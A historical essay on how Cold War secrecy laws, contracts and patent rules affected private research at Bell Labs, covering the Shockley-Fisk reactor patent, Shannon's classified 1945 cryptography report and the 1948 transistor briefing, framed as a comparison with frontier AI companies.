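# Corporate research laboratories and military secrecy in the Cold War, compared with frontier AI companies

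## How military secrecy could reach a private company's research

After the Second World War, private companies carried out much of the American research that mattered most to the armed forces, many of them in laboratories they owned. A government can order its own arsenals to keep their work secret, but a company may publish, patent or sell whatever its scientists find unless a law or agreement prevents it. In the first decade of the Cold War, officials had several such laws and agreements. Each applied under different conditions and left different gaps, so a given discovery could fall under several of them or none. The companies that now train the most capable AI models are also private, which raises the same question of what a government can keep secret when it neither owns the laboratory nor pays for the work.

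### Bell Labs before and during the war

The central case is Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), where physicists invented the transistor in December 1947. AT&T, the American telephone company, set up the Labs in 1925 and owned them jointly with Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, put the staff at about 11,000 in *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962). A third were scientists and engineers, a third were technical aides, and the rest were clerical and support workers. Around 85 per cent of the scientists and engineers developed particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. About 500 people, under 5 per cent of the staff, did research.

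Those figures describe the Labs around 1960. The number of researchers was probably similar in the 1940s. Walter Brattain, who joined in 1929 and co-invented the transistor, recalled in the American Institute of Physics interview *Walter Brattain* (1974) that management had held the group at about 500 from his early days there, though the arrangement was less clear-cut at the start.

AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, and the revenue funded Bell Labs. AT&T could therefore pay researchers who had no product to deliver. This matters for secrecy because a laboratory funded by telephone revenue does not have to sign a military contract to keep its physicists at work.

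The Labs also kept secrets for ordinary business reasons. New employees sold all their future patent rights for one dollar, and Western Electric filed the applications. The Patent Department saw each scientific paper before publication. In the 1930s Brattain and a colleague wanted to describe their work on copper oxide rectifiers (devices that pass current in one direction only) in the house magazine. Oliver Buckley, a senior manager who later became president, thought it too soon, and the article was not published until 1941, about five years later. Not all managers were so cautious. Doherty (1987), in the memoir *James Brown Fisk*, reports that Fisk, a physicist who became president in 1959, said in a 1966 speech that it was short-sighted to hold back publication any longer than a patent application required. In either case the company was deciding about its own property, whereas classification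 is a formal government decision that information must stay secret at a stated level, with penalties for disclosure.

Government secrecy reached Bell Labs before the war, when a secret radar programme began in 1938 at the Labs' site in Whippany, New Jersey. AT&T paid for it at the government's request. Doherty, who ran the work with another engineer, recalled that no available tube produced more than about a kilowatt at their frequency. On 6 October 1940 they tested the multicavity magnetron, a British invention brought across the Atlantic in secret, and estimated that it produced 10-kilowatt bursts at a much shorter wavelength. Within two months a group under Fisk had made sample magnetrons. Western Electric's factories were already building radars for battleships, cruisers and destroyers. Fisk and two co-workers published their account of the magnetron work in 1946, after the war.

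Other companies also worked for the military. General Electric built jet engines for the Army, and DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Secrecy there extended even to the names of materials. William Wilcox, a chemistry graduate whom Tennessee Eastman hired in 1943, worked at a location so obscure that he and his friends called it "Dogpatch", on a metal that everybody had to call "Tuballoy". It was uranium, according to the Nuclear Museum, which recorded his memories. Bell Labs also had a small part in the project. The chemist Bruce Hannay said in an oral history for the Chemical Heritage Foundation that he came to the Labs through Manhattan Project work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the isotopes of uranium.

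*William Bradford Shockley*, Moll's memoir of the physicist who led the semiconductor group, records that in 1946, after the war, the Labs were cutting their staff by 30 per cent from the wartime peak while restarting their prewar research. Much of the new work grew directly out of radar, and the people doing it had spent years under military rules. The law determined which of those rules still applied to them.

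### Classification levels, and a category with a confusing name

In the late 1940s the armed services classified information at four levels. Top Secret, which they had added in 1944, was for information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage to the nation. Secret was for information whose release could do serious damage, and Confidential was for lesser harm. Restricted, the lowest level, was for documents meant to stay in official hands even though a leak would not necessarily be disastrous.

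The military services' authority to classify information came from an order President Roosevelt signed in 1940, which covered military matters. In September 1951, President Truman's Executive Order 10290 kept the four classification levels and let civilian departments across the executive branch use them. Newspapers objected strongly to so many offices being able to classify information. In November 1953, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10501 took that power away from many of those agencies and abolished the Restricted level, leaving the three levels the United States still uses.

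Restricted Data is a legal category that Congress created in 1946 for information about nuclear weapons and materials. It is unrelated to the Restricted classification level, despite the shared word. A manual for an Army radio could be Restricted and contain no Restricted Data. A drawing of a bomb core was Restricted Data and would also carry a classification level, probably Top Secret. Eisenhower's order abolished Restricted, the lowest level, but did not change the nuclear category.

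Executive orders of this kind govern how government departments handle government information. Officials needed a contract or a statute to impose obligations on a telephone company, because the orders alone did not bind it.

### The legal routes

Military secrecy most commonly reached a company's research through a contract. When a military service paid for classified research, the contract included a security clause that bound the company once it signed. The service decided what to classify and at what level. The company agreed to guard the documents, show them only to approved people and get permission before publishing results. It had most of its bargaining power before signing, when it could refuse the contract, narrow it, or pay for a promising line of work itself so that the clause didn't apply. Afterwards it could ask the service to lower the classification or release a particular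 report, but the service could refuse.

A clause like that is harder to apply when the same person might have one project for the telephone company and another for the Navy. Nelson's figure of 85 per cent combines people developing equipment for the network with people developing it for the military, and a measurement made for either purpose could be useful for both. Contract secrecy therefore gave a company a reason to record carefully who had paid for each experiment, because that could determine who was entitled to publish it.

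Nuclear research followed much harsher rules. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress said atomic energy should raise the standard of living and strengthen free competition, subject at all times to "the common defense and security". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the act was the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict information, and it carried over the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project. It defined Restricted Data by subject: the making or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and the use of that material to generate power. The definition did not mention who produced or paid for the data. The successor act of 1954 was just as broad. Its definition, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act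 of 1954, as Amended* (1982), begins with "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and excludes only data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

Lawyers came to call such information "born secret" because it is classified without an official having to stamp it. On a plain reading of the act, a physicist in a company laboratory who worked out a better way to make plutonium would have created Restricted Data by writing it down. Only the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the nuclear programme from the Army, could declassify it. The company could ask the Commission to do so, or seek a contract or licence to continue the work, but it could not publish on its own authority. The act's penalties for disclosure included death if the person intended to injure the United States.

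For decades it was unclear whether the government could enforce this against someone who had never had access to its secrets. In 1979 it went to court to stop the writer Howard Morland from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. Morland had no clearance and had seen no Restricted Data, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes, and the government eventually dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on the question. A large company with a telephone monopoly to protect was unlikely to test it.

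The act also changed what a company could own. James Newman, who had been counsel to the Senate committee on atomic energy, and his fellow lawyer Miller explain in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for "just compensation". Inventions with other uses lost only part of their protection. The lawyers' example is the high-vacuum pump, which helps to separate isotopes but also has other industrial uses. The owner kept the patent for those uses, while the Commission could license rival manufacturers to make pumps for its own plants. Newman and Miller thought the practical loss would be small, since the government would be the only buyer of bomb-making equipment.

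Outside the nuclear field, applying for a patent could lead the government to order that an invention be kept secret. Granting a patent makes the invention public, so laws of 1917 and 1940 let the Commissioner of Patents withhold patents of military value. Newman and Miller believed that the 1940 law did not cover applications filed after the war. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 set up a permanent system. If a defence agency thought disclosing an invention would be dangerous, it could have the Commissioner forbid disclosure, for a year at a time in peacetime. The applicant could appeal or claim compensation.

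Under the Export Control Act of 1949, the Commerce Department could require a company to get a licence before sending strategic goods, or technical data about them, abroad. The State Department ran a separate system for arms. A company that failed to get a licence lost the foreign sale, but it could still sell the device in the United States and describe it in an American journal, which any foreign embassy could subscribe to. Export controls could therefore slow the movement of machines and unpublished know-how, but they did little to contain scientific ideas.

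Security clearances gave named people the government's permission to see classified information. When employees needed access, the company chose whom to put forward and the government decided whether to clear them. The company could move someone without a clearance to other work. A clearance did not legally make company-funded research secret, though its holder had to keep quiet about what the government had shown him. It affected the laboratory more subtly, through what its holder learned. Fisk spent most of 1947 as the Atomic Energy Commission's first director of research, and Shockley advised the military's Joint Research and Development Board from 1947 to 1949. People in such positions knew what the services wanted and feared, so they could guess which of their own company's results would interest the military, even if no one there had asked.

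### Research that no official had to see

Under these rules, a company could publish research it had paid for itself without official review, unless the research concerned nuclear energy. The company did not have to notify any office or wait before publishing. The closest thing to an automatic check was the Patent Office, which read any application the company filed, but in the late 1940s the office's power to impose secrecy was in some doubt.

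The Espionage Act of 1917 punished people who passed on national defence information to the country's injury, but a federal appeals court narrowed it in 1945. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Edmund Heine had sent Germany reports on American aircraft manufacturing, compiled from magazines, catalogues and conversations with people in the trade. The court threw out his espionage conviction. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that passing on the information did not violate the act because the armed services had not tried to keep it secret. After that ruling, prosecuting a company for announcing its own unclassified invention to the newspapers would have been very hard.

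In the remaining cases, secrecy depended on the company's consent. Officials could ask a company to keep research secret, or the company could offer to. AT&T's 1938 radar programme had worked this way, with company funding and government secrecy, apparently without complaint from either side. Bell Labs also chose to show the transistor to the military services a week before the press in 1948. But consent depends on goodwill and on someone at the company noticing that a result has military importance.

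### The reactor patent of Shockley and Fisk

One episode at Bell Labs involved several of these mechanisms, some before they had taken their final legal form. News that the uranium nucleus could split reached American physicists early in 1939. Brattain remembered hearing Niels Bohr announce it at a Columbia University seminar, and Shockley and Fisk immediately starting to work out how much uranium a chain reaction would need. Fisk joined the Labs only later that year, so Brattain probably remembered these events as closer together than they were.

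PBS's *William Shockley* gives a fuller account of the work. The Labs gave Shockley and Fisk a small room and assigned them to find out whether fission could be a source of energy. A chain reaction was hard to sustain because most natural uranium is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons before they have slowed down enough to split the rare uranium-235. While in the shower, Shockley thought of putting the uranium in separate lumps, so that neutrons leaving one lump could slow down in the material between and reach the next at a speed that kept the reaction going. Within two months, they had designed one of the world's first nuclear reactors. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* also credits the pair with independently deriving the conditions for a chain reaction.

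In 1939, before the Atomic Energy Act, no statute made a telephone company's calculations about uranium secret, but physicists had begun to limit what they published. According to an article in Physics Today, Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction years earlier, had persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret and had proposed that scientists share dangerous results only among those working on them. Brattain recalled that, before the government had classified anything, American physicists agreed not to publish. Bell Labs sent the Shockley and Fisk report to Washington, where, according to PBS, officials classified it immediately and kept it even from the government's own scientists. Manhattan Project physicists had to work out the same ideas themselves and learned of the Bell Labs design only after the war.

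Accounts of the patent differ. According to PBS, the authorities fought every attempt by Shockley, Fisk or the Labs to obtain one. In Brattain's version, Western Electric filed an application, and the Patent Office put it in its secrecy file with the others on the subject. When officials opened the file after the war, Shockley and Fisk had the earliest date, but Western Electric withdrew. Brattain gave two reasons: he doubted that the pair had understood how impurities absorb neutrons, which can stop a real reactor from running, and the company felt that the credit belonged to the people who had built one. He also said that the competing claims were deadlocked and that there would have been trouble if the company had persisted.

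Brattain was speaking some three decades later about a patent that was not his, and PBS does not say where its version comes from. The two accounts can be reconciled. *Patenting the bomb*, a historical study of the Manhattan Project's patent system, describes a secret government effort to monopolize patent rights in nuclear energy. Captain Robert Lavender, who handled patents for the wartime research office, told senators in an exchange quoted by Newman and Miller that he had filed applications even on the bomb, because whoever files first has a great advantage in a dispute. He had been trying to guard against a private application with an earlier date than the government's. Officials may well have pressed hard, and Western Electric may still have withdrawn of its own accord, particularly as the 1946 act had left such a patent worth very little wherever a reactor made material for bombs.

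The patent on the first reactor went to Enrico Fermi and Szilard. Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents* dates the application to December 1944 and the grant to May 1955. That month the Atomic Energy Commission sent Szilard a copy, with a letter explaining that the patent had been issued after its subject matter was declassified.

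## Research classified from the start: Shannon's cryptography report of 1945

Shockley and Fisk's reactor report became secret only after Bell Labs had sent it to Washington. Six years later, another Bell Labs paper was classified from the day its author finished it. Claude Shannon, a 29-year-old mathematician, dated "A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography" 1 September 1945, the day before Japan signed its surrender. The paper explains what makes a cipher breakable, which required Shannon to work out how to measure information first. He published the general theory of information in 1948 and the work on cryptography in October 1949. The surviving texts show fairly well what changed before publication, but not who allowed it to be published.

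### The secret telephone

In the 1920s AT&T began protecting overseas radiotelephone calls with a scrambler, the A-3, which split the voice into five frequency bands and shuffled them. According to *Telephone Security* (2008), a history in the National Security Agency's technical magazine, The Next Wave, only six of the 3,600 possible arrangements were usable. R. K. Potter, a Bell Labs engineer, later reviewed eighty patents on speech secrecy and found that all of them worked only until an opponent learned the method.

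In October 1940 the Labs started Project X, which the Army called SIGSALY, to build a telephone secure enough for the highest levels of command. Oliver Buckley, who became the Labs' president that year, began the work without a written contract. The National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian science for the war, later accepted the Labs' proposal. As with its radar programme, AT&T agreed to secrecy before a contract required it.

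The machine measured the strength of the speaker's voice in ten frequency bands and used two more channels for pitch. Every fiftieth of a second it rounded each of the twelve measurements to one of six levels, numbered 0 to 5. It then added a random key number, also from 0 to 5, and kept the remainder after division by six. If the voice level was 4 and the key was 5, the sum was 9 and the machine sent 3. The receiver, which held the same key, subtracted 5, added 6 because the result was negative, and recovered the 4. An eavesdropper who picked up the 3 learned nothing about the voice, because each of the six levels produces a 3 under exactly one of the six keys. In May 1941 Potter and his colleague Harry Nyquist concluded that this addition was secure if the key was unpredictable and its six values were equally likely.

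The SIGSALY voice encryption system needed a very large supply of key. Technicians recorded the noise of gas-filled tubes on phonograph records, each holding twelve minutes of key, and couriers took matching copies to the two ends of the line. A terminal filled about thirty racks. Crypto Museum gives its weight as 50 tonnes and its price as $1 million in 1943. The first official conference, between Washington and London, took place on 15 July 1943, and twelve terminals were in service at various times before 1946.

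Shannon's clearance gave him access to very little of this beyond the problem he was needed for. The Next Wave reports that the engineers consulted him early on about the six-level addition without telling him which system it was for. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Alan Turing, the British codebreaker, came to the Labs in early 1943 to assess the machine for his government, and even he could see it only after high-level negotiations. Revland (2020) quotes Shannon's recollection that Turing spent a lot of time with a speech-scrambling group, though Shannon said he hadn't known the group was protecting calls between Roosevelt and Churchill. (Churchill used the system often, but Roosevelt never did.) In an interview with the engineer Price (1984), Shannon said that he and Turing had never discussed cryptography and had talked about the human brain and computing machines.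 Shannon was recalling these events long afterwards, but his memories fit the official history.

### Sixteen colleagues and a crossed-out stamp

*A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (Shannon, 1945) has a cover sheet with a routing list of twenty entries, made up of three office files, Shannon himself and sixteen colleagues. Three of the colleagues (Potter, Nyquist and R. C. Mathes, who invented the circuit for the six-level addition) had worked on Project X. The list also includes Ralph Hartley, whose 1928 paper on measuring information had set Shannon thinking about the subject, and Walter Shewhart, the statistician known for industrial quality control. It went well beyond the builders of the secret telephone but named no one outside the company. At least one copy later left the company, because the National Security Agency's library held one.

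Every page of Shannon's report is marked "Confidential". On the cover someone has heavily crossed out "Secret", which could mean that an official later lowered the classification or that the first marking was a mistake. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, thinks the report was Confidential when Shannon wrote it. His *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015) compares the report with its two published successors.

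Some of the report's first readers may have found parts of it familiar. According to *Bell Labs' Unsung Heros in the History of Computing*, an undated personal account, engineers on the speech project felt that Shannon had written down what they all already knew. The account is partisan, and the engineers are unlikely to have known the theorems. But Shannon cites a memorandum by Nyquist, dated 30 May 1944, on how redundancy in language affects enciphering. Colleagues with access to the secret work were discussing at least one of the report's main ideas more than a year before he finished it.

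### Perfect secrecy

Shannon's theory assumes that the enemy has unlimited time, knows how the cipher works and knows how likely each possible message was before it was sent. The enemy lacks only the key, the secret setting that sender and receiver share. A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the enciphered text does not change the enemy's odds for any message.

Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. Suppose the enemy already thinks "yes" is 90 per cent likely, the sender picks a key by tossing a fair coin, and the enemy then intercepts a 0. The 0 is either "yes" enciphered with key A, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or "no" enciphered with key B, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The ratio is still nine to one, so the enemy has learned nothing about which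 message was sent.

In general, write M for the message and E for the intercepted text. By Bayes' theorem,

P(M given E) = P(M) × P(E given M) ÷ P(E).

Perfect secrecy requires P(M given E) to equal P(M), whatever the initial probabilities of the messages. This happens only if P(E given M) equals P(E), so every message must be equally likely to produce any given intercepted text.

Shannon could work out from this how many keys perfect secrecy requires. Under any one key, different messages must give different enciphered texts, or the receiver couldn't tell them apart. There are therefore at least as many enciphered texts as messages. Perfect secrecy requires that any message be able to produce any of those texts, and a given message needs a different key to produce each one. So there must be at least as many keys as messages. For a long text in which any sequence of letters might occur, the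 sender needs a random key as long as the text, and can't use it again.

Potter and Nyquist had already satisfied this condition with their phonograph records. AT&T's Gilbert Vernam had patented the addition of a random key to teletype signals in 1919. Shannon proved that no system could achieve perfect secrecy with less key, which ruled out a short, reusable one. He recommended perfect secrecy systems for the highest levels of command, or where there were few possible messages, because heavy traffic required an unmanageable supply of key.

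### How many letters give a cipher away

Most ciphers reuse a short key, and the enciphered text reveals information about the message. To show how quickly this happens, Shannon opened a book at a random point, took the letters "creas" from "increases", and enciphered them with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet. There are only 26 keys, so he could calculate the probability of each possible reading. Four readings still had substantial probability after three letters, two after four letters, and only the true one after five.

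Simple substitution, the cipher used in newspaper puzzles, replaces each letter with a fixed substitute and has far more keys. The first letter has 26 possible substitutes, the second 25, and so on, which gives 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon measured uncertainty by what is now called entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possibility. When all keys are equally likely, H is the logarithm of the number of keys, so the key entropy of simple substitution is log₁₀ 26!, or about 26.6 decimal digits.

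The redundancy of English helps a codebreaker find the key. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₁₀ 26, or about 1.4, digits of information. But E is common, U nearly always follows Q, and whole words recur, so Shannon estimated that an English letter carries only about half that. The remaining 0.7 digits per letter is redundancy. As a rough check, he noted that a reader can usually restore a passage that is missing all its vowels, about 40 per cent of the text.

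Redundancy is what lets a codebreaker recognise a wrong key, because the wrong key usually produces gibberish. At 0.7 digits per letter, each extra letter of intercepted text rules out about four-fifths of the wrong keys still in play (10 to the power 0.7 is about 5). The point at which only one sensible reading is likely to remain is the unicity distance:

unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per letter.

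For simple substitution, Shannon's summary gave log₁₀ 26! as "about 20". Dividing 20 by 0.7 gives 28.6, and he wrote that a unique solution comes at about 30 letters. Diffie points out that the logarithm is about 27. Dividing the more exact 26.6 by 0.7 gives 38 letters. The error survived declassification and appears again in the 1949 paper, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Shannon evidently knew that 20 was too low, since later in the 1945 report he used 26.3 digits for the same key.

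The wrong number is a better guide to an actual cryptogram than 38, the correct result of the division. When Shannon worked through the cipher in detail, he put the unicity point at about 27 letters, and his tests in the 1945 report placed it between 22 and 30. The simple formula overshoots because it counts the whole key, while a short message uses only part of it. Shannon estimated that twenty letters of English contain only about 12 different letters. The substitutes for the other 14 play no part in the message and can be arranged in 14! ways, so the codebreaker can ignore 10.9 digits of key. That leaves 15.7 digits to determine. Twenty letters already supply 14 digits of redundancy, and a few more letters supply the rest.

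A cipher can be hard to solve even when there is enough text to guarantee a unique solution. Shannon calculated that an electronic machine testing a million keys a second would need about three trillion years to try the keys of a simple substitution cipher. But people solve these ciphers in an evening because they can test one letter at a time. He therefore advised designers to spread the statistical patterns of the message over long stretches of text ("diffusion") and to make the relationship between those patterns and the key as complex as possible ("confusion"). The report's most direct military use was this advice on building ciphers that would take an enemy too long to solve.

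### One report becomes two papers

Shannon wrote his classified cryptography report in 1945, three years before "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, in two parts, in July and October 1948. The same journal published his secrecy paper in October 1949. Someone who read the two papers in that order would naturally assume that Shannon had invented information theory for the telephone business and then applied it to codes.

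Diffie compared all three texts and found that the 1945 report contains everything in the 1949 paper and much of the 1948 one. The report has about twice as many words as the 1949 paper. Its opening sections define the measure of information, treat language as a random process and explain redundancy. They also include samples of artificial English, which Shannon made by opening books at random and copying whichever word followed the last one he had written. The samples, one of which begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", reappeared in the published work. Shannon confirmed to Price that he had taken part of the 1948 paper word for word from the cryptography report, which was then still unpublished.

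With the general theory in print, the 1949 paper could begin directly with secrecy systems. Shannon had proved the report's results from its own opening section, but now he referred readers to the 1948 paper. He also gave a less specific reason for assuming that the enemy knows the cipher. In 1945 he had mentioned espionage, captured equipment and prisoners, while in 1949 he wrote only that one must expect an opponent to find out the system eventually. His 1949 example of a message whose odds nobody could estimate was an intercepted communication between Martian invaders. In the report's introduction he had written that the methods could probably be extended to speech secrecy systems. The 1949 introduction does not include that sentence and mentions speech scrambling only as an example of something the paper leaves out.

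Shannon published his general theory of communication first, with no sign of its secret use, and then his theory of ciphers, without describing the SIGSALY machine. SIGSALY stayed secret until the 1970s.

It is less clear whether Shannon thought of the information theory or the cryptography first. Diffie argues that Shannon developed information theory in order to do the cryptography, and cites a footnote in which Shannon promises to set out the general results in a later memorandum. But Shannon told Price that he had started on information theory in 1940, done much of the work at home, and used cryptography as a way of "legitimatizing" it. He hadn't been ready to write up the general theory, whereas in cryptography "you could write up anything in any shape". He was speaking almost forty years later, but about his own work, and the footnote fits his account just as well, since he could have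 been promising a fuller treatment of ideas he already had. Diffie's case is stronger on the order of writing, because Shannon first wrote up much of the theory in a classified document.

A contract could impose secrecy on Shannon's war work much more easily than on the work he did at home. Once both were in the same memorandum, the classification markings covered both. The general theory could be separated again because little in it depended on military information.

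### Who declassified it?

In a footnote to the 1949 paper, Shannon wrote that its material came from a confidential report that "has now been declassified", and he dated the report 1 September 1946. The year is almost certainly a mistake, because the report's cover is dated 1 September 1945 and its serial number begins with 45. History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* also gives 1945, though its version of the serial number differs by one digit from the one in the surviving text.

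The cover sheet is hard to reconcile with the footnote. It bears a stamp ordering that the document's classification be lowered one level every three years and removed after twelve. Counting from 1945, that schedule would have kept the report classified until 1957, eight years after Shannon said it had been declassified.

But the stamp can't date from 1945. It cites a directive of the Department of Defense, which got that name only in August 1949. The espionage warning on the same sheet cites sections 793 and 794 of Title 18 of the US Code, a numbering that Congress adopted in 1948. The three-year and twelve-year timetable matches one that President Kennedy ordered in 1961. Most likely, someone with an old copy still marked Confidential stamped it under a general rule long after the paper was in libraries. That person either didn't know about the earlier release or had no reason to look it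 up. Officials may instead have cleared only the text for the journal and never formally declassified the memorandum. Shannon's footnote is evidence against that, but it is only one sentence and gets the year wrong.

No known record shows who approved the release. Neither Shannon nor Diffie, in his preface, named an office or official. The Army Security Agency would have been a natural place to ask, because after the war it was responsible for the Army's codemaking and was due to take over the remaining SIGSALY terminals, but there is no evidence that anyone did. In Schneier on Security's *Applied Cryptography Foreword*, Diffie remarks that the work was declassified "possibly by mistake", but he gives no evidence. A reviewer who read the text with some care may have had the references to speech secrecy and espionage removed, but Shannon could equally have cut them himself for a civilian journal.

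### What four years cost

Information theory was delayed by less than three years, and classification probably accounts for little of that. Shannon said he wasn't ready to write the theory up in 1945, and the version he published in 1948 went well beyond the opening of the report. Releasing the report earlier would still have given outsiders a useful sketch of the main ideas, including the entropy formula and the explanation of redundancy.

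Secrecy delayed publication of the theory of ciphers by a little over four years, and here too the loss looks small, because so few people outside government were ready to use it. As late as 1979, *Privacy and Authentication* described cryptography as having, until recently, interested mainly soldiers and diplomats. Diffie's foreword calls the open literature barren from 1949 until 1967, when David Kahn published *The Codebreakers*, a history with no new technical ideas in it. If Shannon's paper stood almost alone for those eighteen years, publishing it in 1945 would probably have only extended that period to twenty-two years.

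That argument has a weakness. The field was quiet partly because government cryptographers, from 1952 at the new National Security Agency, did a great deal of research and published almost none of it. If Shannon's report had been published in 1945, when many wartime codebreakers were returning to universities, it might also have found readers who had moved on to other subjects by 1949, though this can't be tested. But if secrecy did hold back civilian cryptography, it must have done more damage in the two decades after 1949 than in the four years before.

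Secrecy also affected Shannon in other ways. IEEE Spectrum's *A Man in a Hurry* says that wartime projects bored and frustrated him, that he did his own research late at night, and that he came away with a lasting distaste for secrecy. His record and connections could have got him a senior government post, but he didn't seek one. A laboratory that depended on people like him had reason to worry about such frustration, even if the government lost nothing by the delay.

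Historians also had an incomplete record. The editors of Shannon's collected papers left out the 1945 report because they believed the later papers contained everything in it. Diffie borrowed the National Security Agency's copy but did almost nothing with it for thirty years because he thought it was the 1948 paper with extra examples. He wrote his preface for a clean edition in December 2015, seventy years after Shannon sent the report to sixteen colleagues.

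## The military briefing before the transistor was announced in 1948

AT&T paid for the invention of the transistor, and no military contract covered the work before 1949, so Bell Labs could have announced it in January 1948. It waited six months, mainly to give its patent lawyers time. It demonstrated the device privately to the armed services a week before the press conference. According to Walter Brattain, the company deliberately avoided asking the officers whether the device should be secret.

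### Two wires on a piece of germanium

Radios, radars and telephone repeaters of the 1940s amplified signals with vacuum tubes, which need a heated filament and time to warm up. The point-contact transistor amplified signals with a small block of germanium, a semiconductor. *The Transistor* (1948), an article in Electronics magazine, explained the physics to engineers. Pure germanium has few electrons free to carry current. An impurity atom with five outer electrons adds a spare electron, which makes the crystal n-type. An impurity atom with three leaves a gap, called a hole. When a neighbouring electron fills the hole, it leaves another behind, so the hole moves through the crystal like a positive charge.

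The inventors soldered a block of n-type germanium to a metal base and pressed two fine tungsten wires onto its upper face, about 0.05 millimetres apart. They applied a positive voltage of about one volt to one wire, the emitter, and a negative voltage of up to 50 volts to the other, the collector. On its own, the collector passed almost no current, because its contact with the germanium resisted flow in that direction. But the emitter released holes into the surface of the crystal, and the collector's negative voltage attracted them, so they carried current across the gap in less than a ten-millionth of a second.

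A change in the emitter current changed the collector current by one to two times as much. The amplification came mostly from the resistance, which was about a hundred times higher on the collector side. Power is the square of the current times the resistance, so a signal of one milliampere carries 0.2 milliwatts in a 200-ohm input circuit and 20 milliwatts in a 20,000-ohm output circuit. *Electronics* gave the typical power gain as 100.

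The early transistor used a tenth of a watt, about a tenth of what a flashlight bulb needs, and worked as soon as someone switched it on. Its military uses were easy to imagine, particularly in portable radios. But it was noisier than a tube, produced only about 25 milliwatts and stopped working above roughly 10 megahertz, far below the frequencies of microwave radar. Officers who saw it in June 1948 therefore had to judge it by how it might improve.

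### Six months of company secrecy

Brattain and John Bardeen, the theorist who worked with him, first obtained a power gain from two closely spaced contacts on 16 December 1947. A week later, Bell Labs executives listened through headphones to speech that the device had amplified. Brattain had told the colleagues in his carpool about an earlier amplifying experiment, then sworn them to secrecy the next night.

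Mervin Kelly, the executive vice president, declared the transistor "Bell Labs confidential", according to *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002), a chapter of the Bardeen biography *True Genius*. Hoddeson compares Kelly's rules to those of the Manhattan Project, but Kelly's reasons were commercial. Bardeen's wife, Jane, had already written to her parents about the invention, and she hurriedly wrote again to ask them to say nothing until the lawyers had arranged the patents.

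The company could lose foreign patent rights by publishing too early. Brattain told the American Institute of Physics that most countries gave inventors some time to apply for a patent after a paper came out. A few countries, including, he thought, Argentina, were outside that arrangement, and someone there could hear a talk and file first. The company worried about those countries only when a patent looked tremendously important.

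The lawyers also had to decide what Bell Labs had invented. Shockley wanted a patent in his own name on the field effect, the use of an electric field to control the current in a semiconductor, because his work on it had led the group to the discovery. The lawyers found that Julius Lilienfeld, a physicist, had applied for a patent on the idea in 1926, so they based the application on Bardeen and Brattain's use of holes. Riordan and Hoddeson, in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, date the first version of the application to 26 February 1948 and the revised one to 17 June.

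Kelly's code name for the project, "surface states", came from Bardeen's theory that electrons trapped at the surface of a semiconductor shield its interior from an outside field. The group had published work on surface states in 1947, so a memorandum with that title would have looked like a continuation of that work. On 21 April 1948 Shockley circulated a notice of a conference on the "surface state job". On 6 May another memorandum set out who should receive copies of the growing number of reports. Before that, Brattain said, people had passed on the rules by word of mouth.

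How many employees knew is less certain. Gordon Teal, who later grew single crystals of germanium at the Labs, said that for some months only people assigned to the project had the facts. Brattain replied that management had assigned a good many, including a group under the engineer H. S. Black that built transistors and measured their noise. Brattain also suspected that the first managers to see the device had waited a few weeks before telling Kelly, in case it turned out to be a flop. By May, enough people knew about the device to hold a vote on its name. According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*, a committee under the research director, Ralph Bown, asked executives and technical staff to choose among half a dozen names, including "Iotatron", and they chose "transistor".

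Over the New Year, Shockley began designing what became the junction transistor, in which layers within one crystal replace the delicate wires. He kept the design secret even from his own group and revealed it only on 18 February, after a colleague's experiment showed that holes could travel through the body of the germanium. Hoddeson thinks he spoke up because Bardeen would soon have reached the same idea.

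These rules resembled classification in daily practice, with code words and limited copies, but the company could drop them at any time. The February patent application was the only document the government had a routine chance to read. The military services later made heavy use of patent review. A report to the U.S. Congress counted more than 41,000 requests for secrecy orders over forty years by the board that advised the Patent Office on the services' behalf. No account of the transistor mentions such a request.

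### The briefing of 23 June 1948

Bown gave the demonstration to a group of officers on 23 June 1948, six days after the revised patent application. PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999) names him as the presenter and gives the same day, but it mistakes the year for 1949. The press conference a week later took place on 30 June 1948. The page also mistakenly calls Kelly the president of the Labs, a post Oliver Buckley still held.

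Brattain is the main witness to what the company intended. In his telling, Bell Labs showed the officers how the device worked and told them it would give the press the same demonstration the following week. Nobody from the Labs raised classification, so it was up to the services to object if they wanted to stop the announcement. Brattain said his colleagues had thought this out "very thoroughly".

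Bell Labs told the officers when it would make the transistor public rather than asking whether it should be secret. If asked, an officer would have had to answer, and Brattain expected him to be "afraid to say no". An officer who cleared the device would be blamed if an enemy later made good use of it, while one who classified it by mistake would mostly inconvenience a telephone company, and hardly anyone would learn of the error. With a date already set, publication would go ahead unless an officer objected and won the argument within seven days.

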